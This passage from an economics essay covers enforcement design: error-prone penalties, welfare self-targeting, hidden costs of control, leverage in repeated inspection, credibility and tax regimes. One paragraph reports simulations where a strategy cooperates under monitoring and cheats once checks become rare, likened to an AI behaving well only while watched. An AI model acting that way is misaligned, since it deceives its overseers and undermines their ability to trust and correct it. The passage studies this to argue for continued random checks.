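which simplifies to *h* < (1 − *q*)/*q*. With 75 per cent accuracy, the threshold is the one-third in the example. With 90 per cent accuracy it is one-ninth, and with 99 per cent it is about 1 per cent. An authority that never made mistakes could raise the penalty without driving out any compliers, because they would never pay it.

Mistaken penalties thus work like a tax on complying, and a heavier penalty raises the tax. The exact threshold depends on effort costs being evenly spread, but Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that the number of compliers can also fall under much more general assumptions.

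Mistakes also weaken deterrence among agents who stay. In the simplest theory, punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken it equally, because each narrows the gap between what compliers and violators expect. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two experiments in which participants decided whether to steal from others, and varied the probability of each mistake. Both mistakes affected deterrence, but punishing the innocent had the larger effect.

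Inspections can cost honest importers money even when inspectors make no mistakes. At the port, an inspection costs an honest importer 40 and a rule-breaking one 140, including the fine. Under the model's assumptions, more frequent inspections reduce the number of compliers if fewer than 40/140 of importers, or about 29 per cent, have enough at stake to keep trading regardless. A higher fine would cost honest importers nothing if inspectors made no mistakes. If inspectors wrongly fined 5 per cent of the honest importers they inspected, a higher fine would reduce the number of compliers when that share was below 5 per cent, and more frequent inspections would do so when it was below about 32 per cent. An office that wants more deterrence and fears losing honest trade therefore has a reason to raise the fine before the inspection rate, unless a wrongful fine would be large enough to ruin a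 small firm.

The marginal-response rule for allocating inspections must also count these departures, because an importer that would never smuggle may still leave if the office inspects it more.

### Rewards for taking part

An authority can offset the tax by rewarding agents it finds compliant. In Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model, raising the reward and lowering the penalty by the same amount leaves the choice between complying and violating unchanged, but makes taking part more attractive. The port could pay importers 40 after each inspection that found nothing wrong. If the inspectors made no mistakes, inspections would then cost honest importers nothing. With 20 inspections per period, the office would pay at most 800.

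Rewards also attract violators when the authority makes mistakes. Suppose the authority in the main example replaces the penalty of 1 with a reward of 1 for apparent compliance. High-benefit agents behave as before. All the low-benefit agents now take part, but half of them violate in the hope of being rewarded by mistake. In the population with 200 high-benefit agents, compliers increase from 300 to 500 and violators from 100 to 500.

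Fast-lane status is a reward of this kind. It may keep some honest importers from leaving the trade, but if the vetting is unreliable, it will also attract importers who hope to pass as honest.

### Who gives up when applying is harder

Welfare programmes provide some of the best evidence on whom an application process deters. Unlike a customs office, a welfare agency usually wants to reach the people who gain most from its help, but both want to discourage unqualified applicants without losing qualified ones.

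Indonesia's PKH programme pays very poor households an average of about $130 a year for up to six years. Officials cannot easily observe how much a household consumes, so their eligibility test estimates it from about 30 facts, such as its roof material and whether it owns a motorbike. In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned 400 villages to two ways of using this test. In 200 villages, officials listed households that might qualify, visited them and enrolled those that passed. In the other 200, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the test. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average, including the value of its time.

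Poor households were much more likely to apply. About 61 per cent of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 39 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent at the 95th percentile. The table shows the share of households that ended up receiving benefits.

| Households | Had to apply | Officials chose whom to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% | 16% | 7% |
| Richer half | 1% | 2.5% |

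Recipients in the villages where households had to apply consumed 21 per cent less than recipients elsewhere. In a larger sample, the difference was 18 to 19 per cent.

Such a small burden could sort households because a test followed it. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6 per cent chance of qualifying, so even a short trip was hardly worthwhile. Alatas and colleagues modelled the decision to apply and concluded that the expectation of failing the test explained most of the sorting, which did not depend on rich people finding a queue more burdensome than poor people do. Background checks for a fast lane deter smugglers for the same reason.

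The sorting also depended on what households knew. At village meetings, organisers explained that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions, but did not reveal the exact formula. Some better-off households would have passed because they happened to own few of the listed assets, and more of them might have applied if they had known this. A customs office that published its exact vetting criteria would similarly risk attracting applications from smugglers whose records looked clean.

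Making the application harder did not improve the sorting further. Alatas and colleagues randomly varied the distance to the registration site, which averaged 0.27 kilometres in some villages and 1.83 kilometres in others. Applications were about 15 per cent higher where the site was close, and the increase did not differ detectably between rich and poor. The estimates are imprecise, but any effect on sorting consistent with them is much smaller than the effect of having to apply at all. The extra distance therefore appears to have burdened applicants without selecting among them.

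Even under the mild version, about four in ten of the poorest households, the people it was meant for, did not apply. The mild version still did better than the usual procedure, partly because officials following the usual procedure had failed to visit many poor households. When Alatas and colleagues simulated testing every household, the test reached the poorest at least as well as the application process did, but also enrolled many more households that were not poor.

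### When friction deters the wrong people

In the United States, a comparable burden had the opposite effect. The Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices from 2000 onwards. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether applicants are disabled. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The agency did not choose the offices at random, but nothing Deshpande and Li could observe consistently predicted when a chosen office would close.

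Applications fell by 10 per cent after a closure, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 per cent. The average postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter, which suggests that nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded. In the comparison areas, about 55 per cent of applications succeeded. The decline lasted for at least the two years studied.

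| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never awarded benefits | 5% |
| Awarded benefits only on appeal | 34% |
| Awarded benefits at first, recovery possible | 17% |
| Awarded benefits at first, recovery not expected | 3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| Finished college | 5% |

The closures mainly deterred people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Their claims may have been the hardest to document, which would have made the lost help matter more, but the data do not show this directly.

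Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 per cent of the fall in applications after offices closed to the longer drive and 54 per cent to congestion at neighbouring offices, with the rest due to other difficulties of switching offices. Applications also fell by nearly 5 per cent in the areas those neighbouring offices already served. They estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar saved if the government's standard of disability is the right one, but were worthwhile if only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits.

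Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that burdens could improve targeting, because a time-consuming application would deter people with high earning power, whose time is worth more. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the same model gives the opposite result if applying takes more mental effort for less able people. A US disability claim involves detailed forms about treatment, medication and work history, so losing help with it probably affected mental effort more than travel.

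Friction can improve targeting in rich countries. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who offered Americans help applying for food assistance. The people who enrolled because of this help were healthier and received smaller benefits than existing recipients, so the difficulty of applying had been keeping out people with less need.

An honest small importer without a compliance department is in much the same position as the disability applicants who lost their local office. It would pass the vetting for the fast lane but may not manage to complete the application. Customs staff could help with the forms without relaxing the checks. That help might also be useful to smugglers, so it is safest where the later checks, rather than the difficulty of the forms, keep them out.

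### The hidden costs of control

Agents who stay may still react badly to being controlled. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. Each agent received 120 points and could give up any number of them. The principal started with none and received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the decision to the agent or set a minimum contribution. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

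Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum contribution. If all agents were purely selfish, control could only help the principal, because they would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one. With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 12 points on average, compared with 25 when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17, compared with 23. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were nearly equal, because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill. The principal therefore did worst with a low minimum, which offended willing agents without extracting much from selfish ones. Most of the agents who reacted negatively to control said that they saw it as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their freedom.

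The losses come from agents who would have given more than the minimum anyway, so a principal who could recognise them would gain by controlling only the others. Suppose four agents in five would give 25 points if left alone and 15 if the principal set a minimum of 10, while the fifth, who is selfish, would give nothing if left alone and 10 under the minimum. The average contribution is 20 if the principal controls no one, 14 if it controls everyone, and 22 if it controls only the selfish agent.

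In 2007, Dirk Sliwka offered an explanation that does not rely on agents taking offence. In his model, some agents are selfish, some are fair, and others are conformists who do what they believe most people do. The principal knows more than the agents about how common fair behaviour is. A principal who expects mostly selfish agents would lose by trusting them, so the decision to trust is a credible signal that fairness is the norm, and conformists then behave fairly. If the principal imposes control, conformists infer that selfishness is common and behave selfishly.

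If importers resent distrust, a customs office could reduce the damage by tactfully explaining why it inspects them. If they are conformists, they respond to what the inspections imply about other importers, which courtesy will not change. Truthfully announcing that nearly all importers had passed an audit might do more to keep conformists honest.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

Later experiments generally found hidden costs of control, but these were not always large enough to lower the principal's payoff. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated Falk and Kosfeld's 5-point and 10-point minimum versions four times, with 476 participants in total. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but this reduction usually did not outweigh the extra points that the minimum forced others to give. The original result is therefore better evidence that some people react badly to control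 than that control generally lowers a principal's payoff.

The reaction also depends on how the principal imposes control. In other experiments, hidden costs were smaller when a minimum did not single out one agent, when it protected something the principal already owned, or when the agents had a say in it. By these standards, a customs inspection that every importer faces should cause little resentment. The law already requires accurate declarations, so an inspection takes away no choice that importers were entitled to make.

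A minimum contribution also differs from an inspection because it makes some choices impossible rather than just riskier. Dickinson and Villeval (2008) studied monitoring more directly, in an experiment where principals could pay to check agents' work. Most agents worked harder when monitored. Effort fell only when monitoring passed a certain level, and this depended partly on whether the principal and agent had a personal connection. Importers may therefore react less to inspections by a government department than students do when they know that a particular person has chosen to distrust them.

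Hidden costs also arise only if an agent has some goodwill to withdraw. An importer can show goodwill by reporting its own mistakes, asking about an unclear tariff code or warning the office about a suspicious supplier. No inspection rate can compel all of this. An importer that resents its treatment could stop doing these things but still file correct declarations, and the office's count of compliant importers would not change.

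### Honest agents in the standard lane

If every importer faces the same inspection rate, an inspection reveals nothing about whether the office trusts a particular firm. Once the office creates a fast lane for importers it trusts, a firm in the standard lane can infer that it is not trusted. The firm may then resent the same amount of inspection that it would have accepted without resentment if all importers were treated alike.

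This does little harm if the types separate fully, because the standard lane then contains only adversaries, who comply because of the expected fine and have little goodwill to lose. It does more harm if honest importers end up there because they could not complete the application, lacked the necessary records or imported too rarely to make it worthwhile. A firm that imports twice a year must meet much the same entry requirements as one that imports every week, but avoids far fewer inspections by joining. It may also earn too little from importing to tolerate the standard lane, like the low-benefit agents in Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model.

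Suppose 10 of the port's 80 trusted importers are small firms that would never smuggle but cannot meet the entry requirement. The standard lane then holds 30 importers. The fast lane uses 3.5 of the office's 20 inspections, and the remaining 16.5 cover 55 per cent of the standard lane instead of 80 per cent. If the office adjusts the entry requirement so that all the other importers choose the same lanes as before, about 88 importers comply, compared with 94 under full separation and 85 in a single lane.

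Each of the ten small firms now expects inspections to cost it 22, compared with 8 in the single lane. If all ten stop importing, the office again has enough inspections to deter every adversary, but only 84 importers comply, one fewer than in the single lane. The compliance rate still rises, from 85 to 93 per cent.

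## What changes when trust is earned by past conduct?

A small importer that cannot meet an entry requirement might still earn lighter inspection by keeping a clean record. Many regulators work this way and most often check the firms they have recently caught. Firms then have a reason to comply beyond avoiding a fine, because good conduct now brings better treatment later. But a patient smuggler can also build up a good record and earn lighter inspection.

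### Harrington's two groups

In the 1980s the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules that regulators hardly enforced. In one of his examples, repeated in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), Connecticut's regulators issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, which averaged $221. Firms that compared this threat with the cost of compliance should have broken the rules.

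In Harrington's 1988 model, a regulator divides identical firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm in the strict group that is inspected and found complying has some chance of returning to the lenient group. Firms that aren't inspected stay in their current group.

The numbers below come from Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory test of the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

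| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an inspection | Violators move to the strict group | Compliers return with 90% probability |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period, and the firm values next period's costs at 90 per cent of today's. In the strict group, complying costs 50 more than the expected fine, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate.

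A firm that looks ahead will choose differently. Let *L* and *S* be the total expected costs, now and in future, of a firm that starts in the lenient or the strict group, violates whenever it is in the lenient group and complies whenever it is in the strict one. Then

*L* = 10 + 0.9(0.8*L* + 0.2*S*)

*S* = 200 + 0.9(0.45*L* + 0.55*S*)

The 0.45 is the 50 per cent chance of an inspection multiplied by the 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group after it. The solution is *L* ≈ 599 and *S* ≈ 877, so a place in the lenient group is worth about 277. A firm in the strict group complies because a single violation would save it 50 immediately but lose it a 45 per cent chance of returning next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112.

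Economists call this effect *leverage*. In the example, a firm in the strict group would comply at any cost up to 352.5, which is more than the fine. A firm that considered only one period would not comply at that cost even if punishment were certain.

In the lenient group, the same firm violates because complying would cost it 200, while violating costs about 60, counting both the expected fine of 10 and the one-in-five chance of moving to the strict group. Over time, the firm spends 69 per cent of periods in the lenient group and complies in the other 31 per cent, when it is in the strict group.

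Firms enter the lenient group by complying and stop complying once they are in it, so the firms with trusted status are the ones breaking the rules. Because all the firms are identical, a firm's group reflects only its recent inspection results, not its type.

Some sorting occurs if firms differ in compliance cost. At the same inspection rates and fines, a firm with a cost of 7 always complies, so it never leaves the lenient group once it is there. A firm with a cost of 375 never complies and stays in the strict group once it enters. A regulator could then learn something from a firm's group, although the lenient group would still contain many violators with costs in between.

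### Challenges to the model

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond showed that the results may not hold when firms have private information.

In the example above, the two groups together use about 29 inspections per 100 firms. If the regulator instead inspected every firm at that rate and always imposed the fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88. Firms with a cost of 200 would never comply, but firms with a cost of 50 always would. Under the two-group scheme, both kinds of firm violate while in the lenient group and comply 31 per cent of the time overall. The scheme therefore lowers total compliance if more than 31 per cent of firms have the lower cost. A regulator that does not know how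 costs are distributed cannot tell whether leverage will help.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, kept Harrington's assumptions but changed how firms enter the strict group. In Harrington's scheme, the regulator has to inspect the lenient group to find violators to move. Friesen showed that the regulator can avoid those inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random. Firms in the strict group comply because they still have to pass an inspection to get out.

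The table compares schemes under which firms with a compliance cost of 200 comply 31 per cent of the time and no fine can exceed 300.

| Scheme | Inspection rate, lenient group | Inspection rate, strict group | Inspections per 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, no movement | 0% | 67% | 205 |
| Harrington's scheme at its cheapest | 5% | 39% | 155 |
| Friesen's scheme | 0% | 30% | 92 |

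In Friesen's scheme, the regulator moves about 13 per cent of the lenient group into the strict group each period, and any firm that passes an inspection returns to the lenient group at once. This resembles the random crackdowns described earlier, except that the regulator needs fewer than half as many inspections to deter firms, because those in the strict group have the prospect of leaving it.

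Moving firms between groups at random can raise compliance only to a limited extent, because firms violate whenever they are in the lenient group. High compliance therefore requires moving them back to the strict group very quickly. For the firms in this example, the scheme cannot achieve more than about 68 per cent compliance. No scheme of this kind helps a regulator that wants full compliance, because every firm, even in the lenient group, would have to face an expected fine above its compliance cost.

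Harrington's scheme also has a drawback that Friesen's shares. In 1991 Harford and Harrington noted that under Harrington's scheme identical firms control pollution by different amounts, which raises the total cost of a given reduction. They still concluded that once the regulator has set a standard, treating firms according to their records is the cheapest way to reach a given level of compliance.

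Inspection errors would matter more if the regulator added a permanent third group for repeat offenders. Joseph Greenberg's 1984 model of tax audits has such a group, and the threat of being placed in it can greatly reduce violations. But Cason and Gangadharan observe that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period. A system based on past conduct therefore needs a way for wrongly punished firms to regain trust.

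### Tolerance in exchange for compliance elsewhere

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offered a different explanation for the same puzzle. A regulator often deals with one firm in several areas, such as air and water pollution, and may overlook violations in one area if the firm complies in another.

Suppose a firm is regulated in two areas, complying costs it 15 in each, and the largest possible penalty is 10 per violation. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm violates in both areas and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm pays only 15 by accepting, so it complies in one area instead of neither.

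The same offer reduces compliance by a firm whose costs are 5 in each area, because that firm was already complying in both and now needs to comply in only one. Like the two-group scheme, the offer works only if enough firms have compliance costs above the penalty, and the regulator may not know whether they do.

Both theories imply that a regulator can have good reasons to let off a violator it has caught, and that outsiders can do harm by stepping in. In the United States, private citizens can sue polluters under the Clean Water Act. Heyes points out that such suits could reduce compliance if the regulator rewards firms with tolerance, because a firm gains less from earning lenient treatment if citizens may sue it anyway.

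### Leverage in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan recruited 114 students at Purdue University, who each chose 61 times whether to comply or violate across seven versions of the two-group scheme. The versions differed in the cost of complying and in the chance of returning to the lenient group after a clean inspection in the strict one. After each period, the version had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, which gave participants a reason to think ahead. The table shows how often they complied.

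| Cost of complying | Chance of return | Lenient, predicted | Lenient, observed | Strict, predicted | Strict, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 85% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 27% | 100% | 78% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 82% |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 51% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 63% |
| 375 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 19% |
| 375 | 90% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 36% |

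Leverage matters most when the cost is 200. Harrington's theory predicts that raising the chance of return from 10 to 90 per cent would then increase strict-group compliance from zero to 100 per cent, but it rose only from 51 to 63 per cent. In the last three versions each participant played, when they had more experience, it rose from 53 to 71 per cent. The effect was statistically significant.

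The participants responded to incentives in the right direction but did not always choose the most profitable option. They made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the results well with a model of this kind, and found no sign that risk aversion was responsible. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues used neutral labels instead of "comply" and "violate" and found similar rates, 12 per cent in the lenient group and 75 per cent in the strict group.

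The most robust prediction was that participants in the lenient group would often violate, and they did so at least 73 per cent of the time unless complying cost almost nothing. A customs office that moved importers to its fast lane after one clean inspection could expect similarly frequent violations from any importer that had complied only to get there.

An office can reduce this problem by auditing past periods as well as future ones. Alm and colleagues compared two tax-audit rules in a 1993 experiment. Under the first, an audit that found cheating guaranteed audits in the next two periods, so participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. Under the second, an audit that found cheating led to audits of earlier periods, for which participants could no longer change their reports. Compliance was higher under the second rule. Customs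 offices can use this rule when importers keep records, but a pollution regulator often cannot measure last year's emissions.

### Escalating penalties for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a form of this approach under the Clean Air Act. It labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", which exposes them to more inspections and higher fines. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The following year, it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, and regulators doubled the fine. It left the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

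Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that pollution damages would rise by 164 per cent if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more severely but collected the same total in fines. To keep damages unchanged without escalation, regulators would have to increase fines by 519 per cent, to more than six times their current level.

These figures come from simulations because no American regulator has tried abolishing escalation. Blundell and colleagues used seven years of data on plants in heavily polluting industries, about 2.3 million quarterly observations, to build a model in which each plant decides when to invest in pollution control. From the plants' behavior, they estimated how strongly plants must have wanted to avoid investments, fines and high-priority status. They then changed the fines in the model and calculated how the same plants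 would respond.

Escalation saves fines because the threat of heavier ones leads most plants to invest before they incur them. A plant pays little for a first violation and has time to fix the problem. It pays heavily only if it fails to do so. Steeper escalation would achieve little more, since doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damages by only about 3 per cent.

The results depend on a model that assumes plants correctly anticipate how regulators will treat them. The simulations change fines but not the inspection policy, so they measure the value of escalating penalties better than the value of separate inspection lanes. Detailed pollution data were also missing for most plants.

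The study complicates Raymond's objection. Plants differed in their costs, which regulators could not observe, and Blundell and colleagues argue that this makes escalation more useful. A regulator that cannot set a separate fine for each plant can let low-cost plants fix their problems early and reserve high fines for plants that do not. Private costs can therefore strengthen one scheme based on past conduct while undermining another. The EPA's high priority violators also had the highest violation rates, whereas Harrington's strict group complies, which suggests that the EPA's categories partly reflect lasting differences between plants.

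This is compatible with Shimshack and Ward's finding that an extra dollar of fines prevents more violations among infrequent violators, because that finding does not account for the incentive to keep a good record.

### Behaving well in order to cheat later

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studied an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, where the person taking the advice doesn't know which. An enemy can gain by telling the truth for a while, because truthful advice on small matters makes a later lie more believable. The enemy lies when the stakes are high enough to justify giving up its reputation.

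An adversarial importer can treat a fast lane in the same way. Suppose that behaving well costs it 10 per period in forgone smuggling, and that after a probation it can smuggle one large shipment before the office expels it. If it discounts the future as in Harrington's example, a 12-period probation deters this plan unless the shipment is worth more than about 254. A 24-period probation raises that threshold to about 1,154. A longer probation deters much larger frauds, but makes every honest importer wait longer for lighter treatment.

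No fixed probation period works if an importer can gain an unlimited amount from a single betrayal. An office may do better to limit that gain, for example by capping the value of consignments in the fast lane and raising the cap gradually. An importer's good conduct with shipments of toys is little evidence of how it would behave with a container of cigarettes.

The value of fast-lane status provides some protection against fraud. In the port example, an untempted importer saves 30 per period by being in the fast lane. An adversary that expected to save the same amount every period would lose about 270 in future savings if the office expelled it. If a large fraud were always discovered afterwards, the adversary would commit it only for a prize above that amount. The status then works like a bond, deterring small frauds but not large ones.

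The office must also consider how closely an importer was inspected while it earned its record. At the port, adversaries comply in the standard lane too, so a clean record there is no evidence that an importer is the trusted type. Its conduct under light inspection would be more revealing, but the office sees less of it.

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated games in which trusting a partner means monitoring them less. One strategy checks its partner every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, then checks only occasionally. A rival strategy cooperates until the checks become rare, then cheats in every round. Perret and colleagues compare this second strategy to an AI system that behaves well only while its developers are watching.

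The more often a partner keeps checking after trust begins, the less damage an exploiter can do. In a game of 50 rounds where trust begins after three, an exploiter cheats its partner about 4 times on average before discovery if the partner still checks a quarter of the time, and about 21 times if the partner checks only 4 per cent of the time.

In the simulations, agents copied strategies that earned more, and careful trust remained common despite exploiters. It increased cooperation most in games with a strong temptation to cheat. In one example of such a game, however, reducing the later checks from 25 to 4 per cent lowered cooperation, while the same change raised it in games with weaker temptations. Checking only occasionally also helped when agents sometimes cheated by accident, because a partner that missed a single mistake did not retaliate. The simulated agents were equals, so the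 exact rates do not carry over to a customs office, but the results support keeping more random checks in the fast lane when violations are more profitable.

### What missed inspections reveal about the inspector

Importers also judge the office by its record. If it announces a high inspection rate and then does not inspect, they may conclude that it lacks the staff to do so. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that does not know whether its inspector can work properly. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one can choose low or high effort.

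In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2 per cent of the time and a functioning one audits 20 or 80 per cent, depending on effort. Suppose the firm initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely and expects a functioning inspector to exert the higher effort.

| | Probability that inspector is constrained | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 41% |
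| After one missed audit | 83% | 15% |
| After two missed audits | 96% | 5% |

With the penalties in the example, a firm that considers only the current period violates when it expects an audit rate below 22 per cent. One missed audit is enough to remove deterrence, even if the inspector is making every effort. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a *capacity trap*.

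Firms that care about the future wait longer before violating, because in the model a detected violation ends the relationship and any chance of later gains. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads every firm willing to violate to do so, if the constrained inspector's audit rate is low enough and the inspector is not already too confident that the firm is honest. The runs that guarantee this can be very long. In the example, 575 missed audits are enough when firms discount the next period by 10 per cent, although violations could begin much earlier.

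A single audit can restore much of the lost deterrence. If an audit that found nothing followed the two missed audits in the table, the probability that the inspector is constrained would fall from 96 to about 38 per cent. The audit would also make the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which could weaken the inspector's reason to keep auditing.

Lukyanov also compares inspection systems with the same average audit rate but different amounts of variation between inspectors. If the constrained inspector could audit 10 per cent of the time and the functioning one only 72 per cent, the firm would still initially expect a rate of 41 per cent. After one missed audit it would expect about 25 per cent, still enough to deter it in the current period. A customs service might therefore preserve deterrence by moving staff from its best-equipped ports to its weakest ones.

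Missed inspections damage the office's credibility more in a standard lane than in a fast lane. If the office has promised to inspect 80 per cent of the time, an importer has good reason to doubt the promise after two or three periods without an inspection. At a promised rate of 5 per cent, an importer has a 36 per cent chance of going 20 periods without an inspection even if the office keeps its word. An understaffed office that cuts inspections will therefore lose credibility fastest with the adversaries it most needs to deter.

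### Keeping promises after the types are known

An office with enough staff may still not want to do what it announced. Under full separation in the port, inspections in the standard lane find nothing, because all the violators are in the fast lane. An office that had to show results would be tempted to move its inspectors to the fast lane, and adversaries who expected this would start smuggling again. Harrington's scheme has the same weakness, because the regulator must keep inspecting a strict group in which everyone complies and go easy on a lenient group in which everyone violates.

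The principal may also be tempted to use what agents have revealed against them. Economists call the result the *ratchet effect*, after a problem in Soviet planning. A factory that exceeded its target received a higher one the next year, so managers learned to hide how much they could produce.

The earlier example of casual and keen buyers shows how this can prevent separation. The seller offered quality 3 for €12 and quality 5 for €22, and a keen buyer, who values each unit of quality at €5, gained €3 from either. Suppose the seller meets the same buyers again the next year and remembers what they chose. A buyer who chose quality 5 has revealed they are keen, so the seller charges them the full €25 and they gain nothing. A keen buyer who chose quality 3 seems casual, so the seller offers them quality 4 for €16 and they gain another €4.

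To persuade keen buyers to reveal themselves in the first year, the seller would have to compensate them for losing that €4 by cutting the price of quality 5 to €18. But casual buyers value quality 5 at €20, so they would buy it too and decline the higher price next year, and the two types would pool. To keep them apart, the seller would have to distort its products further, for instance by cutting the casual buyers' first-year product from quality 3 to quality 1. The seller would need neither the price cut nor the further distortion if it could commit to repeating the original offers.

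Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied this problem in 1988 for a regulator and a firm that alone knows its costs. They found that when costs can take any value within a range, a regulator that cannot commit to future terms cannot get every type of firm to reveal its cost in the first period.

Honest importers face a similar risk when they apply for a fast lane. Suppose entry costs an honest importer 42, and the lane saves it 30 a year for two years. The importer applies if it trusts the office to keep the bargain. But once the importer has paid, the office could restore ordinary inspections in the second year or demand further access to its records. An importer that expects to lose the second year's benefit will not pay 42 to save 30, so it stays in the standard lane with the smugglers.

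Adversaries may also be reluctant to reveal themselves. If staying out of the fast lane marks an importer as a likely smuggler, and the office responds by reopening that importer's old declarations, smugglers have more to gain from imitating honest firms. The office then has to set a higher entry requirement to keep smugglers out, and honest importers have to meet it to get in.

A law can make the office's promise more credible by listing the grounds for withdrawing fast-lane status and giving importers a right of appeal. It could still let the office increase inspections when screening fails, as shown by recorded violations or by a rise in violations found by random checks across the whole lane, but not merely because an importer has shown that it can bear more of them. The office would then sometimes have to keep inspecting a suspected importer lightly until it found evidence that met the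 legal standard.

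## What have real two-track systems shown?

The most detailed plan for letting agents sort themselves comes from tax law. In *Revealing Choices*, Raskolnikov (2009) proposed that American taxpayers choose between two enforcement regimes when they file their annual return. The *deterrence regime* would resemble the existing system, perhaps with much higher fines. The *compliance regime* would have low fines, but taxpayers who chose it would have to accept conditions that are burdensome to anyone trying to game the system.

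Raskolnikov calls taxpayers *gamers* if their decisions depend mainly on the expected penalty. Gamers correspond roughly to the adversarial type, and everyone else, including people who pay out of duty, habit or guilt, to the trusted type. Heavy fines and publicised prosecutions deter gamers but may discourage people who pay willingly, while helpful advice and friendly audits do the reverse. A tax authority that could separate the two groups could use each method on the group it suits.

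### Which gamers would the conditions deter?

Some gamers are *avoiders*, who take positions that the law might support, such as a doubtful deduction for a home office. Others are *evaders*, who have no legal argument, such as people who hide a foreign bank account and state on their return that they have none.

Two of Raskolnikov's conditions are aimed at avoiders. In any dispute, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, would win unless the taxpayer disproved its position with clear and convincing evidence. Disputes would also go to binding arbitration instead of court. An avoider who accepted these conditions would give up nearly all chance of winning.

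Let *k* be a gamer's chance of losing a dispute in the deterrence regime, and *r* the chance that a gamer who loses must also pay a fine. The fines, as multiples of the unpaid tax, are *f*₁ in the deterrence regime and *f*₂ in the compliance regime, where the gamer is certain to lose. If the chances of audit and detection are the same in both, the gamer prefers the deterrence regime when

*k*(1 + *rf*₁) < 1 + *rf*₂

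The table applies this to $100 of unpaid tax that an auditor has already questioned. The fine is 20 per cent of the tax in the compliance regime and 100 per cent in the deterrence regime. The probabilities for the two avoiders come from Raskolnikov; those for the evader are added here as an illustration.

| Gamer | Chance of losing | Chance of a fine after losing | Expected cost, compliance regime | Expected cost, deterrence regime | Deterrence fine above which the gamer switches |
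|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious avoider | 50% | 10% | $102 | $55 | 1,040% |
| Aggressive avoider | 80% | 60% | $112 | $128 | 67% |
| Evader | 100% | 90% | $118 | $190 | 20% |

The cautious avoider chooses the deterrence regime, as intended, and would do so even if the fine were ten times the tax. The aggressive avoider and the evader choose the compliance regime. That regime's conditions take away a chance of winning, which is valuable only to someone with a respectable argument. High fines therefore sort the gamers in reverse, because the worst offenders have the most reason to enter the lenient regime.

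Raskolnikov recognised this problem. A deterrence fine two or three times the compliance fine (40 to 60 per cent here) would keep even aggressive avoiders out of the compliance regime but would deter less. Evaders would still prefer the compliance regime at any deterrence fine above 20 per cent, so these two conditions cannot satisfy incentive compatibility for them.

The proposal includes several other features, which would affect different groups.

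| Feature of the compliance regime | Gamers it would put off | Gamers it would miss | Effect on honest taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality for tax advice from accountants | Avoiders who plan with accountants | Evaders who lie to their accountants, and people who do their own taxes | Small, unless they value privacy for its own sake |
| Consent for foreign banks to disclose accounts | Evaders with money offshore | Evaders with unreported cash income | Almost none |
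| Disclosure of working papers on uncertain tax positions | Companies with aggressive tax plans | Individuals without such papers | Small, and it may settle real doubts |
| Stricter standards and heavier penalties for tax preparers | Avoiders who need professional help | Evaders who lie to their preparers, and people who do their own taxes | More cautious advice |
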